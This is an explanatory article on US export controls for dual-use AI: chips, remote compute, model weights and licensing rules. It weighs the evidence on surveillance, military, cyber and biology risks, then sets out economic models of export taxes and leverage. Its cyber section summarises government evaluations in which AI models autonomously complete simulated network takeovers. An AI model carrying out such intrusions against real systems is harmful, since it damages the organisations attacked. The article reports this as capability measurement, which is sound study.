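# Free trade and export controls on dual-use AI

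## What counts as dual-use AI, and how does an export control work?

Export controls on artificial intelligence require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain chips, machines, software or technical knowledge to certain places or buyers, or for certain uses. The United States has built an elaborate set of these controls since October 2022, aimed mostly at China. Supporters hope the controls will keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, while critics say they burden useful trade and can be evaded by a determined buyer. The dispute is hard to settle because the same chips and models can do both commercial and military work.

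Such technology is usually called dual-use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls this trade through its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A short passage of the EAR, *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR*, gives the official US definition. An item is dual-use if it has civil applications as well as applications related to the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

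Almost any powerful chip or general-purpose AI model meets that definition. The same processor can, without modification, rank videos, train a chatbot or run simulations for a weapons laboratory. Regulators therefore have to set limits based on performance, destination, named customers or particular uses. Besides dual-use goods, BIS rules cover purely civilian items and some military items that do not warrant the stricter arms-export regime.

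Proliferation means the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or people. It can happen through trade, theft, publication or independent invention, and trade controls do little about the last three. Selling a thousand AI chips to a hospital chain is not proliferation, but the worry is that some other buyers could use the same chips to develop a dangerous capability.

Free trade requires a government to keep tariffs low, give every trading partner the same terms, and not ban or ration what crosses its border. An export control departs from the last two requirements, since it treats a buyer in Shanghai differently from a buyer in Osaka, and refusing a licence bans that sale.

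### What crosses the border

"AI" is not one traded good. At least six different things cross borders, and a government's grip on them varies a great deal.

| What crosses | Can anyone count it? | Can customs stop it? | Can the recipient copy it at no cost? | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Yes | Yes | No | No, but parts and servicing can stop |
| Chips | Yes, until resale | Yes, if officers find them | No | No |
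| Rented computing | Yes, by the operator | No, nothing ships | No | Yes, by ending access |
| Hosted models | Yes, by the developer | No | The answers, not the model | Access yes, answers no |
| Model weights | Only while few hold them | No | Yes | No |
| Know-how | No | Hardly | Papers yes, skill no | No |

Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, are among the easiest technologies to police because they are large, expensive, few in number and dependent on their makers for parts and engineers. But American firms do not make all of them, so a US control also depends on foreign availability, the extent to which a buyer refused by one supplier can get an equivalent elsewhere. The United States therefore needs other countries that make these machines to adopt similar controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the part of the EAR that sets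 out their scope, Japan added immersion lithography and other advanced tools to its own control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands added this equipment to its list in September 2024.

Chips are countable too, but they are small, valuable and easy to resell, and nobody can recall them after delivery. BIS keeps some control over hardware and software that runs only with a licence key the buyer must renew, because it puts the key under the same export control as the product it unlocks. If BIS later blacklists the buyer, the next key needs an export licence even if the original sale did not.

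Renting computing power lets a company use chips without taking possession of them. A company in Shenzhen, for example, can use processors in a Malaysian data centre over a network, which export lawyers call remote access. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that selling this access fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies made use of this. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes them renting capacity abroad, including in Southeast Asia, on chips they could not import. Customs officers have nothing to inspect, but the operator meters every hour of use and can cut a customer off the same day, which a chip exporter cannot do.

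A hosted model resembles rented computing in that the user sends queries to the developer's servers and gets answers back, but never holds the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. The developer can close an account but cannot retrieve answers already given, so a user who has obtained working attack code can still use it.

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model, alter it and make more copies at no cost. Once a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), no one can count the copies or recall them. Borders matter rather little even for unpublished weights, and the US rules partly reflect this. Under Part 734, sending unclassified software or technology abroad is not an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to a set standard and does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such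 as China. The rules instead control the means of access, so someone who knowingly hands over a password or decryption key that will release controlled material needs the same permission as for handing over the material itself.

Know-how spreads through papers and people. Papers can be copied freely, but the skill of running a large training job spreads only as fast as employers can hire people who have it.

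### The tools of control

An item is "subject to the EAR" when BIS has jurisdiction over it, but exporting it may not require a licence. Whether the seller must apply for one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Each of the tools deals with one or more of these factors.

The Commerce Control List gives every listed product a code, and AI chips for data centres fall under 3A090.a. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that this code covers processors above set levels of total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is essentially a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area,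 and including it makes it harder for a designer to avoid the controls by selling several small chips instead of one large one.

A licence is the government's permission for a transaction that would otherwise be illegal. BIS sets a review policy for each kind of case, and depending on that policy, a licence requirement can mean anything from paperwork to near-certain refusal. Legal 500 notes that most shipments of advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, but BIS starts from a presumption of approval. A few pre-approved recipients there don't need one.

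An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for, whatever its destination. Supercomputers are the standard example. A seller may need a licence to ship a component to an assembler in a third country if the seller knows the assembler will build it into equipment for a supercomputer in China. Because the requirement depends on what the seller knows, much compliance work consists of questioning customers.

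The Entity List names particular companies and institutions. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that BIS added 13 organisations in October 2023 for their work on chips and AI. A listed firm can avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary, so in September 2025 BIS extended them to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. In November it suspended that change until 9 November 2026.

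A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States. Part 734 treats the release as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer from China, working in California on a temporary visa, looks over the controlled production technology for an AI chip, the employer has exported that technology to China. A conversation or a look at the equipment can be enough. The rule does not apply to object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

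BIS can also inform a single company privately, through what is called an is-informed letter, that specified transactions need a licence. Under a provision that BIS added in November 2026, it could use such a letter to tell a server maker that its shipments to a certain data centre carry an unacceptable risk of diversion. For foreign-made goods, BIS may give the notice orally, with a written version to follow within two working days. Such a notice is far quicker to issue than a public rule. It binds only the firm that receives it, and competitors may not know it exists.

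Ordinarily, a product made abroad comes under US export rules if controlled US parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of the most heavily sanctioned destinations. For certain lithography machines bound for advanced chip plants, the threshold is zero, unless the country that first exports them has put them on its own control list. This exemption gives allies a reason to adopt their own controls.

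The foreign direct product rule applies regardless of how much American content a product contains. A chip made in Taiwan with no American parts can be subject to the EAR if one essential machine in the factory, even a testing machine, is the product of specified US technology or software. BIS designed an early version of the rule for the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and adapted it to other Chinese organisations in 2022, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. The version for AI chips now applies to shipments anywhere in the world. BIS interprets it broadly enough to cover Chinese products, and warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking US rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

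Published information, however, is exempt from the EAR. Unclassified technology or software qualifies once its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it further, for example by posting it on an open website. The exemption also covers manuscripts submitted to a journal and fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Oddly, this means that a result a laboratory keeps secret is within the government's jurisdiction until the laboratory releases it to everyone. On its face, the exemption also covers open model weights.

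The exemption for published material is a policy choice, and BIS has made exceptions to it. BIS still controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that are ready to feed into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a gun. For the gun files, at least, regulators decided that a file that works on its own is closer to a product than to information.

### One server, from factory to data centre

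Consider a server with eight AI chips, which an American company designs and a data centre in Malaysia orders at the end of 2026.

The designer sends its files to a foundry (a contract chip factory) in Taiwan. Sending controlled technology out of the United States is an export, so the designer may need a licence before any chips are made. Because the foundry makes the chips with American tools, they fall under US rules even though they have never been in the United States.

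The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that certain advanced logic chips are data-centre AI chips until someone shows otherwise. In January 2025, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and packaging firms. Since November 2026, those firms have needed a licence to ship such a chip anywhere if its designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This can affect firms in friendly countries. Designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

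A manufacturer in Taiwan next mounts the chips on boards and builds the server. The chips keep their controlled status inside the foreign-made machine.

A shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport, meaning a movement between two foreign countries, and it can need a US licence just as an export can. Until November 2026, Malaysia was not among the roughly 40 destinations for which these chips always needed a licence. They now need one for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. If the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, the seller needs a licence wherever the server is going.

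The seller must also find out whom the data centre serves. It needs a licence if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, which works out at roughly 16,000 TPP each. Eight such chips provide about 128,000 TPP, or about one per cent of the threshold. But the threshold applies to all the computing power these customers receive at the centre and any linked centres, so even a small order can need a licence.

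Export controls still apply after delivery. If the operator sells the server to another firm in Malaysia, the sale is an in-country transfer and may require a new licence. BIS holds that a licence may also be required if the operator keeps the server but starts renting it to Chinese customers above the threshold, though WilmerHale doubts that the bureau clearly has legal authority for every part of this position.

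### US controls from October 2022 to November 2026

The stated aim, in the words of a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, is to restrict China's ability to "both purchase advanced computing chips and manufacture advanced chips critical for military advantage". The scope of the rules has changed in these steps:

- **7 October 2022:** BIS imposed new controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, mainly for China and Macau, and restricted related dealings by Americans anywhere in the world, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) summarises.
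- **17 October 2023:** BIS replaced its test of how fast chips exchange data with one of performance density, added more equipment and, by Mondaq's count, extended licensing to 43 countries to stop purchases through intermediaries.
- **2 December 2024:** BIS created two more foreign direct product rules and put high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, under control, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* sets out.
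- **Mid-January 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that also covered some model weights.
- **16 January 2025:** BIS published the due-diligence rule for foundries and packaging firms.
- **May 2025:** The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and left the earlier chip controls in place.
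- **30 September 2025:** BIS extended Entity List restrictions to majority- and half-owned foreign affiliates, a change that it suspended six weeks later.
- **July 2026:** BIS amended its country groups in favour of the United Arab Emirates.
- **19 November 2026:** A rule on remote access took effect that, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), also added the five new licence destinations and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

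## Does trade in AI spread dangerous capabilities?

Export controls on AI are based on the assumption that selling the technology abroad gives someone a dangerous capability they would otherwise lack. This is true only if the buyer receives the technology, uses it to cause harm, and had no easy substitute. The evidence for this varies a lot across surveillance, military AI, cyberattacks and biology.

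### Surveillance systems

The most systematic evidence concerns facial recognition, which a city can use to find a lost child or a protest organiser. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) built a database of international deals in this technology from 2008 to 2021. They started from the sources behind a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the firms named in that report and of 2,878 surveillance-AI companies in a financial database. Software picked out possible deals and research assistants checked them. The resulting database contains 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had 250 of them and the United States 215.

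China exports a lot in general, so the raw count doesn't mean much. The economists therefore compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced technology, such as robotics and genomics. For each pair of countries among the 100 largest economies, they recorded whether the pair traded in a category at all, and adjusted for distance and the size of both economies. An exporter other than China was about 36 percentage points less likely to have a surveillance-AI deal with a given country than to sell it one of the other products, while China was about 12 points more likely. The 47-point difference is their measure of China's comparative advantage.

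They then split the importers by a standard democracy score. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its other advanced exports. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10 points, but the equivalent US figure is close to zero. Chinese aid does not explain the pattern, and neither do the limits that IBM, Microsoft and Google placed on their own sales, because a smaller version of the pattern appears in deals from before 2018, when the first of those limits began.

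Judging by the timing, many of the autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI probably did so to keep control. When unrest in one of these countries was one standard deviation higher, the chance that it signed a Chinese surveillance deal that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on what else the economists controlled for. The lowest of those estimates falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Imports did not rise ahead of the unrest, and there was no similar pattern in mature democracies or in purchases of American surveillance AI or other advanced Chinese goods. Imports of Chinese arms, however, also rose with unrest.

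It is much less clear whether surveillance AI helped the governments that bought it. The quality of elections also declined in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that one caused the other, since a government that is becoming more repressive may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. The decline was about as large when the supplier was American, which supports this caution, though that estimate is noisier. Only one of the 21 heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter buyers. This difference is suggestive, but the sample is very small.

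The data cover only announced deals and include contract values for only about 5 per cent of them. Nobody can tell from an announcement what equipment arrived, whether the police used it, or whether the buyer could have found something similar at home. Even so, the data are good evidence that trade delivers a repressive tool disproportionately to governments with a motive to use it. This evidence is harder to use in support of US chip controls, which restrict sales to China, because the sales that look most worrying here are Chinese exports. Chip controls would affect those exports only indirectly, if they made Chinese systems worse or more expensive.

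### Chips and models for the Chinese military

Most of what outsiders know about military purchases comes from procurement records. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests for bids, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has read thousands of them. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, the PLA is seeking AI for every domain of warfare, including systems to help officers choose targets.

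A tender shows only that a buyer wants something. A supplier still has to win the bid and deliver the goods, and the military unit has to make them work. Much of the public argument leaves out these steps. The data company WireScreen analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 named a specific AI chip. Nvidia's A100, which has needed a US licence for China since October 2022, appeared in 177 records, and the faster H100 in 58. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) presents this as proof of acquisition. But according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, the same records do not show whether controlled chips ever reached the military. The records also cover years when buying an A100 was legal.

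In 2022 a company called Sitonholy won a bid worth about $117,000 to supply data-processing accelerators to a PLA cyber unit. The records don't show whether it delivered them. Two years later the US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy for acquiring American items to support the PLA's modernisation, so officials evidently believed that some items had got through.

The tenders are more informative about intended uses. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 for electromagnetic and infrared modelling. WireScreen found a cyber unit that wanted servers with A100-class chips to run a password-cracking program. McFaul and Bresnick also describe another PLA unit that asked for computing time instead of chips, seeking 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer whose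 operator could provide Nvidia processors.

The scale of these purchases is disputed. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that it was silly to suggest the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" when China had more than enough chips of its own. Some of the counts are small. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), from a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 56 restricted chips, enough to fill seven eight-chip servers, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. In a later report, C4ADS (2026) argued that its figures almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents. The largest contract that WireScreen found was much bigger, a $55 million computing cluster for the National University of Defense Technology. McFaul and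 Bresnick, who favour tighter controls, concede that they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips, and note that many of the tenders require domestic technology.

Even when it is clear what is being bought, the intended use is often unclear. C4ADS flagged purchases of networking equipment for a hospital's AI platform and a facial-recognition server for a "smart classroom" at a university for ethnic minorities. It also flagged a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for chips to control a container terminal remotely. The stated purpose is civilian, but the university has also supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state defence manufacturer. A licensing officer who saw only the order form could not tell whether this was a port project, a naval one or both.

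The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* describes the same difficulty with seven universities that have close ties to the defence industry, all of them on the Entity List. At the six with data, between 13 and 26 per cent of graduates who found work in 2019 went to defence contractors. Those shares are high by most standards, but most of these graduates went elsewhere at all six universities. One of the seven asked for servers to process data from drones, but most of the records The Wire China reviewed did not list a use.

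Models are easier for the PLA to get than chips. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents over six months in 2025 that called for tools using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. That is a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. The tasks that McFaul and Bresnick found range from translation to commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and "intelligent attack" on a cyber training range. It is unclear whether these systems work. Reuters reporters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish that all the products existed (Taipei Times, 2025).

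A Chinese supplier can adapt a Chinese model for a Chinese army unit without any cross-border trade. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that newer private firms and research institutes play a substantial part in supplying the PLA with AI, and that some of the institutes have no well-documented defence links. Blocking exports to known military buyers would not affect this supply.

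McFaul and Bresnick draw the opposite lesson. They point out that DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, so anything that slows China's civilian laboratories should eventually slow the army that borrows from them. This reasoning explains why Washington restricts sales to companies with no military business, but it is sound only if the army needs the latest models. Last year's model may be good enough to translate documents, though coordinating a drone swarm may well require a newer one. Chip controls also do not prevent distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers, which Chinese developers have reportedly done with American models.

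### Cyberattacks

With cyberattacks, the model itself may supply much of the skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on simulated company networks. An attack on one of them takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next-best model averaged 16.

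A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same network in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. But the newer Mythos Preview also finished a second network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

AISI made these networks easier to attack than most real targets. Mythos Preview started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but says it does not know whether it could attack well-defended ones. The same skills help defenders, who can use a model to find and fix a weakness before anyone exploits it.

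A developer can refuse to sell access to a hosted model like GPT-5.5, but other developers soon publish open-weight models that are nearly as capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in 2026 that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Refusing to sell to an attacker might therefore delay them by around half a year, until a similarly capable model is free to download.

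A delay of about half a year matters when capability is growing this fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the leader can handle tasks roughly a third to just over half as long. This calculation is rough, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten the trend. The delay also gives defenders time to patch their systems, but a customer whom every seller turned away would still get the later model.

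### Biology

The usual worry in biology is that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through work that used to need an expert. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants, 77 were randomly chosen to have access to both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

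The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The models may still have helped, because so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Among people with AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, the researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made things worse,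 to 2.62 times. AI users also tended to get further through the steps before failing.

Participants' experience suggests why the benefit was modest. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong reagents, and a beginner may not spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because some laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching.

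The trial ran from June to August 2025 with the models of that time, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Newer models may help novices more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials, which an amateur working alone would have to find. The result may also not hold for trained biologists, who are better at catching a model's errors. For the models of mid-2025, at least, there is no good evidence that buying access would have enabled many novices to make a virus.

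### Sales compared with other routes

Trade rules are best suited to cases where a seller can question the buyer and refuse the sale. Surveillance contracts, chip shipments and paid accounts on hosted models all involve such a seller, as does the initial sale of chips that are later smuggled.

Publication differs from a sale because there is no particular buyer to refuse. The PLA can use DeepSeek's weights without asking a foreign company for anything, and the internet-only group in the biology trial relied on public videos and papers. Even without the US exemption for published material, a licence requirement could work only before release.

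Theft is harder to study because it does not appear in procurement records, and neither AISI's tests nor the biology trial covered it. Export licensing will not stop someone prepared to steal a model's weights, so the practical defence is the developer's own security.

People also carry skills across borders, in both directions. The Wire China spoke to a graduate of Beihang University, one of the seven universities with defence ties. The University of Illinois had offered him a federally funded doctorate but withdrew the offer because of that connection. He earned his doctorate at another American university and now teaches in the United States. The deemed-export rule would apply if an employer showed him controlled technology, but it does not cover the general skills he brought with him or gained there.

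None of these studies counts how many governments, groups or individuals gained a dangerous capability *because* they bought something. To count them, a researcher would need to know what each buyer received, what they did with it, and what would have happened without the sale. Only the biology trial has a proper comparison group, and it tested novices rather than real buyers. For chips, the most useful evidence may be in the US government's licence files. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won approval with similar ones who were refused, and see how many of the refused applicants found another supplier, rented computing power abroad or gave up.

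## When is it worth giving up a profitable trade for security?

Even when a sale gives a foreign army something it could not get elsewhere, stopping the sale may cost more than the added security is worth. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make, and a company in Shenzhen that values it at $50,000 buys it for $30,000. Seller and buyer each gain $20,000, and a government that bans the sale eliminates both gains. Economists favour free trade largely because most exchanges benefit both sides in this way.

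But the two companies have no reason to think about anyone else. If the chip helps an army aim its missiles, the harm to people within range appears in neither company's accounts. Economists call such harm an externality. The textbook example is a factory that pays nothing for the smoke it emits and so emits too much.

The textbook remedy is a tax equal to the harm, known as a Pigouvian tax. If the chip does an expected $5,000 of harm, a $5,000 tax leaves the sale profitable, and the sale should go ahead because it does more good than harm. If the expected harm is $60,000, the tax exceeds the $40,000 the two companies together gain, and they call off the deal. An externality therefore justifies some restriction, but it justifies a ban only when the harm outweighs the gain on nearly all the sales the ban would stop.

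That is clearly not true of dual-use goods as a whole. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) reports that the product categories EU customs flagged as dual-use made up 45 per cent of world trade by 2023, up from 25 per cent in 2007. Much of the trade in those categories is for civilian use.

### A break-even example

Suppose a government is deciding whether to ban the sale of one more chip. Let *h* be the security harm the chip would do and *s* the share of banned chips that the buyer replaces from other sources. Let *m* be the seller's lost margin and *d* the later cost to the seller's country of any investment the ban prompts the rival to make in its own industry. The ban pays if

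*h*(1 − *s*) > *m* + *d*.

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. They are based on the same $20,000 margin and show how much harm a chip must do for a ban to break even.

| Share replaced (*s*) | Break-even harm if *d* = 0 | Break-even harm if *d* = $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $25,000 | $62,500 |
| 0.5 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.8 | $100,000 | $250,000 |

If the buyer can replace four of every five banned chips, an export ban prevents only a fifth of the harm but still costs the seller all the profit from those sales. To justify the ban, the chips would therefore have to be four times as dangerous as they would if the buyer could replace only one in five.

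The harm is an average over all the customers the government cannot tell apart. If one chip in five would reach the military, each of those chips would have to cause $125,000 of harm to justify the ban at *s* = 0.2 and *d* = 0, or $500,000 at *s* = 0.8. Refusing a known military buyer is much easier to justify than refusing a whole country, provided the buyer cannot get the chips through someone else.

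The lost profit can also differ from an estimate based on the order book. When chips are scarce, the seller can offer a refused chip to the next customer and lose almost nothing. But if a control cannot separate dangerous customers from harmless ones, the seller loses the profit on both. In June 2026, for example, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's leading models for all non-US persons, even those inside the United States. According to Lawfare, this effectively required the company to shut the models off worldwide, until the government withdrew the order less than three weeks later.

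The formula ignores the buyer's loss. A government may accept that if the buyer is in a rival country, but less readily if the buyer is in a friendly one. A bigger problem is that nobody can observe the harm, *h*. Still, a government that bans a chip with a $20,000 margin, when the buyer can replace half of the chip's capability, is implicitly assuming that the chip would do more than $40,000 of harm.

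### How high should an export tax be?

Alekseev and Lin estimate the value of security in a similar way, from what governments already spend on it. Their simplest model has two countries, each with households and a defence department that buy from the same firms. Each government sets its trade taxes and defence budget to get the best combination of household consumption and military strength relative to the other country's. At that point, the last dollar it spends on defence is worth as much as a dollar left with households. In this model, making the foreign military pay 1 per cent more for its supplies is worth 1 per cent of the home defence budget.

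From this they derive the best export tax. With simplified notation, it is

*t* = (1 + *R* × *S*) / *E*,

where *t* is the tax as a share of the price including tax, *S* is the share of the exports that goes to the foreign military, and *R* is the home defence budget divided by the foreign one. *E* measures how easily buyers do without the product: if the price rises by 1 per cent, they buy *E* per cent less.

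If the foreign military buys nothing, the formula reduces to 1/*E*, the markup a monopolist would charge. Security adds the term *R* × *S*. Suppose the two defence budgets are equal and the foreign military takes 20 per cent of the exports. With *E* = 4, security raises the best tax from 33 to 43 per cent of the pre-tax price. If buyers can more easily go elsewhere, so that *E* = 8, security raises it only from 14 to 18 per cent.

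The formula implies a ban when *t* reaches 1, because the tax is then infinite relative to the pre-tax price. With *E* = 4, this would happen if every buyer was military and the home defence budget was three times the foreign one. With *E* = 2 and the same budget ratio, it would happen if a third of exports went to the military. A ban can therefore be the best policy, but only for a product that is hard to replace and that the foreign military buys in large quantities.

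In practice, governments often choose between banning an export and not restricting it at all. Alekseev and Lin show that a ban can then be the second-best policy if the ideal export tax would have been high enough. The United States is close to this position because its Constitution forbids export taxes.

Taxing an input also hurts the exporting country, because some of the input comes back inside imported goods. Alekseev and Lin give a hypothetical example in which, for every dollar of American chips sold to China, about 20 cents' worth goes to the Chinese military and 10 cents' worth returns to American buyers in electronics. A fuller version of the formula subtracts the returning share from the security term. With equal defence budgets, this would reduce the term from 0.20 to 0.10.

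They then calibrated a larger model to a possible conflict between the United States and China, using 2018 data. They inferred from US military spending that the government values winning at 2.5 times annual US GDP. This figure depends heavily on how many weapons each side already has, and falls to 36 per cent of GDP if the model leaves out existing stockpiles. The best US export taxes, applied without allies, would shift the military balance by 1.7 per cent and raise US welfare by 0.2 per cent. Part of that military gain disappears if China can tax its households more to protect its defence budget. Subsidies and taxes that move domestic resources into defence production would shift the balance by about 11 per cent.

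These results give reason to doubt that export controls are a powerful weapon in general, but they are less informative about AI. In the model, a chip is a component that an army buys, like an aircraft engine. The model leaves out innovation and the spread of knowledge, so it cannot account for chips used to train an AI system that then improves many other weapons. Alekseev and Lin acknowledge that Nvidia's AI chips may be a bottleneck for innovation even if ordinary semiconductors are easy to stockpile and replace.

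### Trade as a source of leverage

The break-even formula counts only the harm that a sale does to security. A sale can also help security if it makes the buyer depend on the seller. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote about this in a 1945 book that describes how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain as much leverage as possible over its neighbours (IMF, 2026). In the model from *International Power* (2025), countries plan their imports before they know whether a dispute will break out. If one does, the buyer cannot quickly change suppliers, so the seller can extract concessions by threatening to stop exports.

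*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains why large countries are especially good at making such threats. In its model, firms buy inputs from one another under contracts that courts cannot fully enforce. A firm keeps its promises mainly because a supplier it cheats will refuse to deal with it again. A dominant country, which the paper calls a hegemon, can coordinate its firms and partners so that a target loses several relationships at once if it defies the hegemon in one.

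Suppose obeying an American demand would cost a European company $50 million. Losing access to American chips would cost it $30 million, and losing access to dollar payments would cost it $40 million. Neither threat would be enough on its own, but together they put $70 million at stake, so the company obeys. In the model, targets comply voluntarily, so the hegemon can't make demands that would cost them more than refusing. The sectors most useful to the hegemon supply inputs that many firms need and can't easily replace.

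Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon's power to punish cheating has mixed effects on the world economy. It makes more trade possible, and some of the hegemon's demands reduce harms. But the hegemon also demands payments and steers production in its own favour, so the world ends up worse off than under an impartial planner with the same power. They apply the model to US pressure on European companies to stop using Huawei equipment. The equipment is more valuable when others use it too, so persuading some companies to drop it makes it less attractive to companies that Washington cannot pressure.

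The theory implies that export controls create leverage through a threat the target can avoid by complying. A permanent ban removes the incentive to comply, because the target has already lost the trade and cannot win it back. But the theory does not settle whether a ban is worthwhile. In a separate overview of their approach, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger say that they leave out military issues, which are the main reason for controlling AI chips. Alekseev and Lin include the military but take the chance of conflict as given, so their model leaves out bargaining.

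Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, study networks rather than individual buyers and sellers. They assume that companies looking for efficiency tend to converge on a few hubs, because a service becomes more valuable as more people use it and newcomers connect to whatever is already popular. One such hub is SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and the domestic laws and agencies to use that authority, can collect information that passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

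Histories of two networks support the theory. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both monitor other countries and cut them off, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could gather information without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off. These cases show that market size alone does not give a country this power, though two cases cannot prove a general theory.

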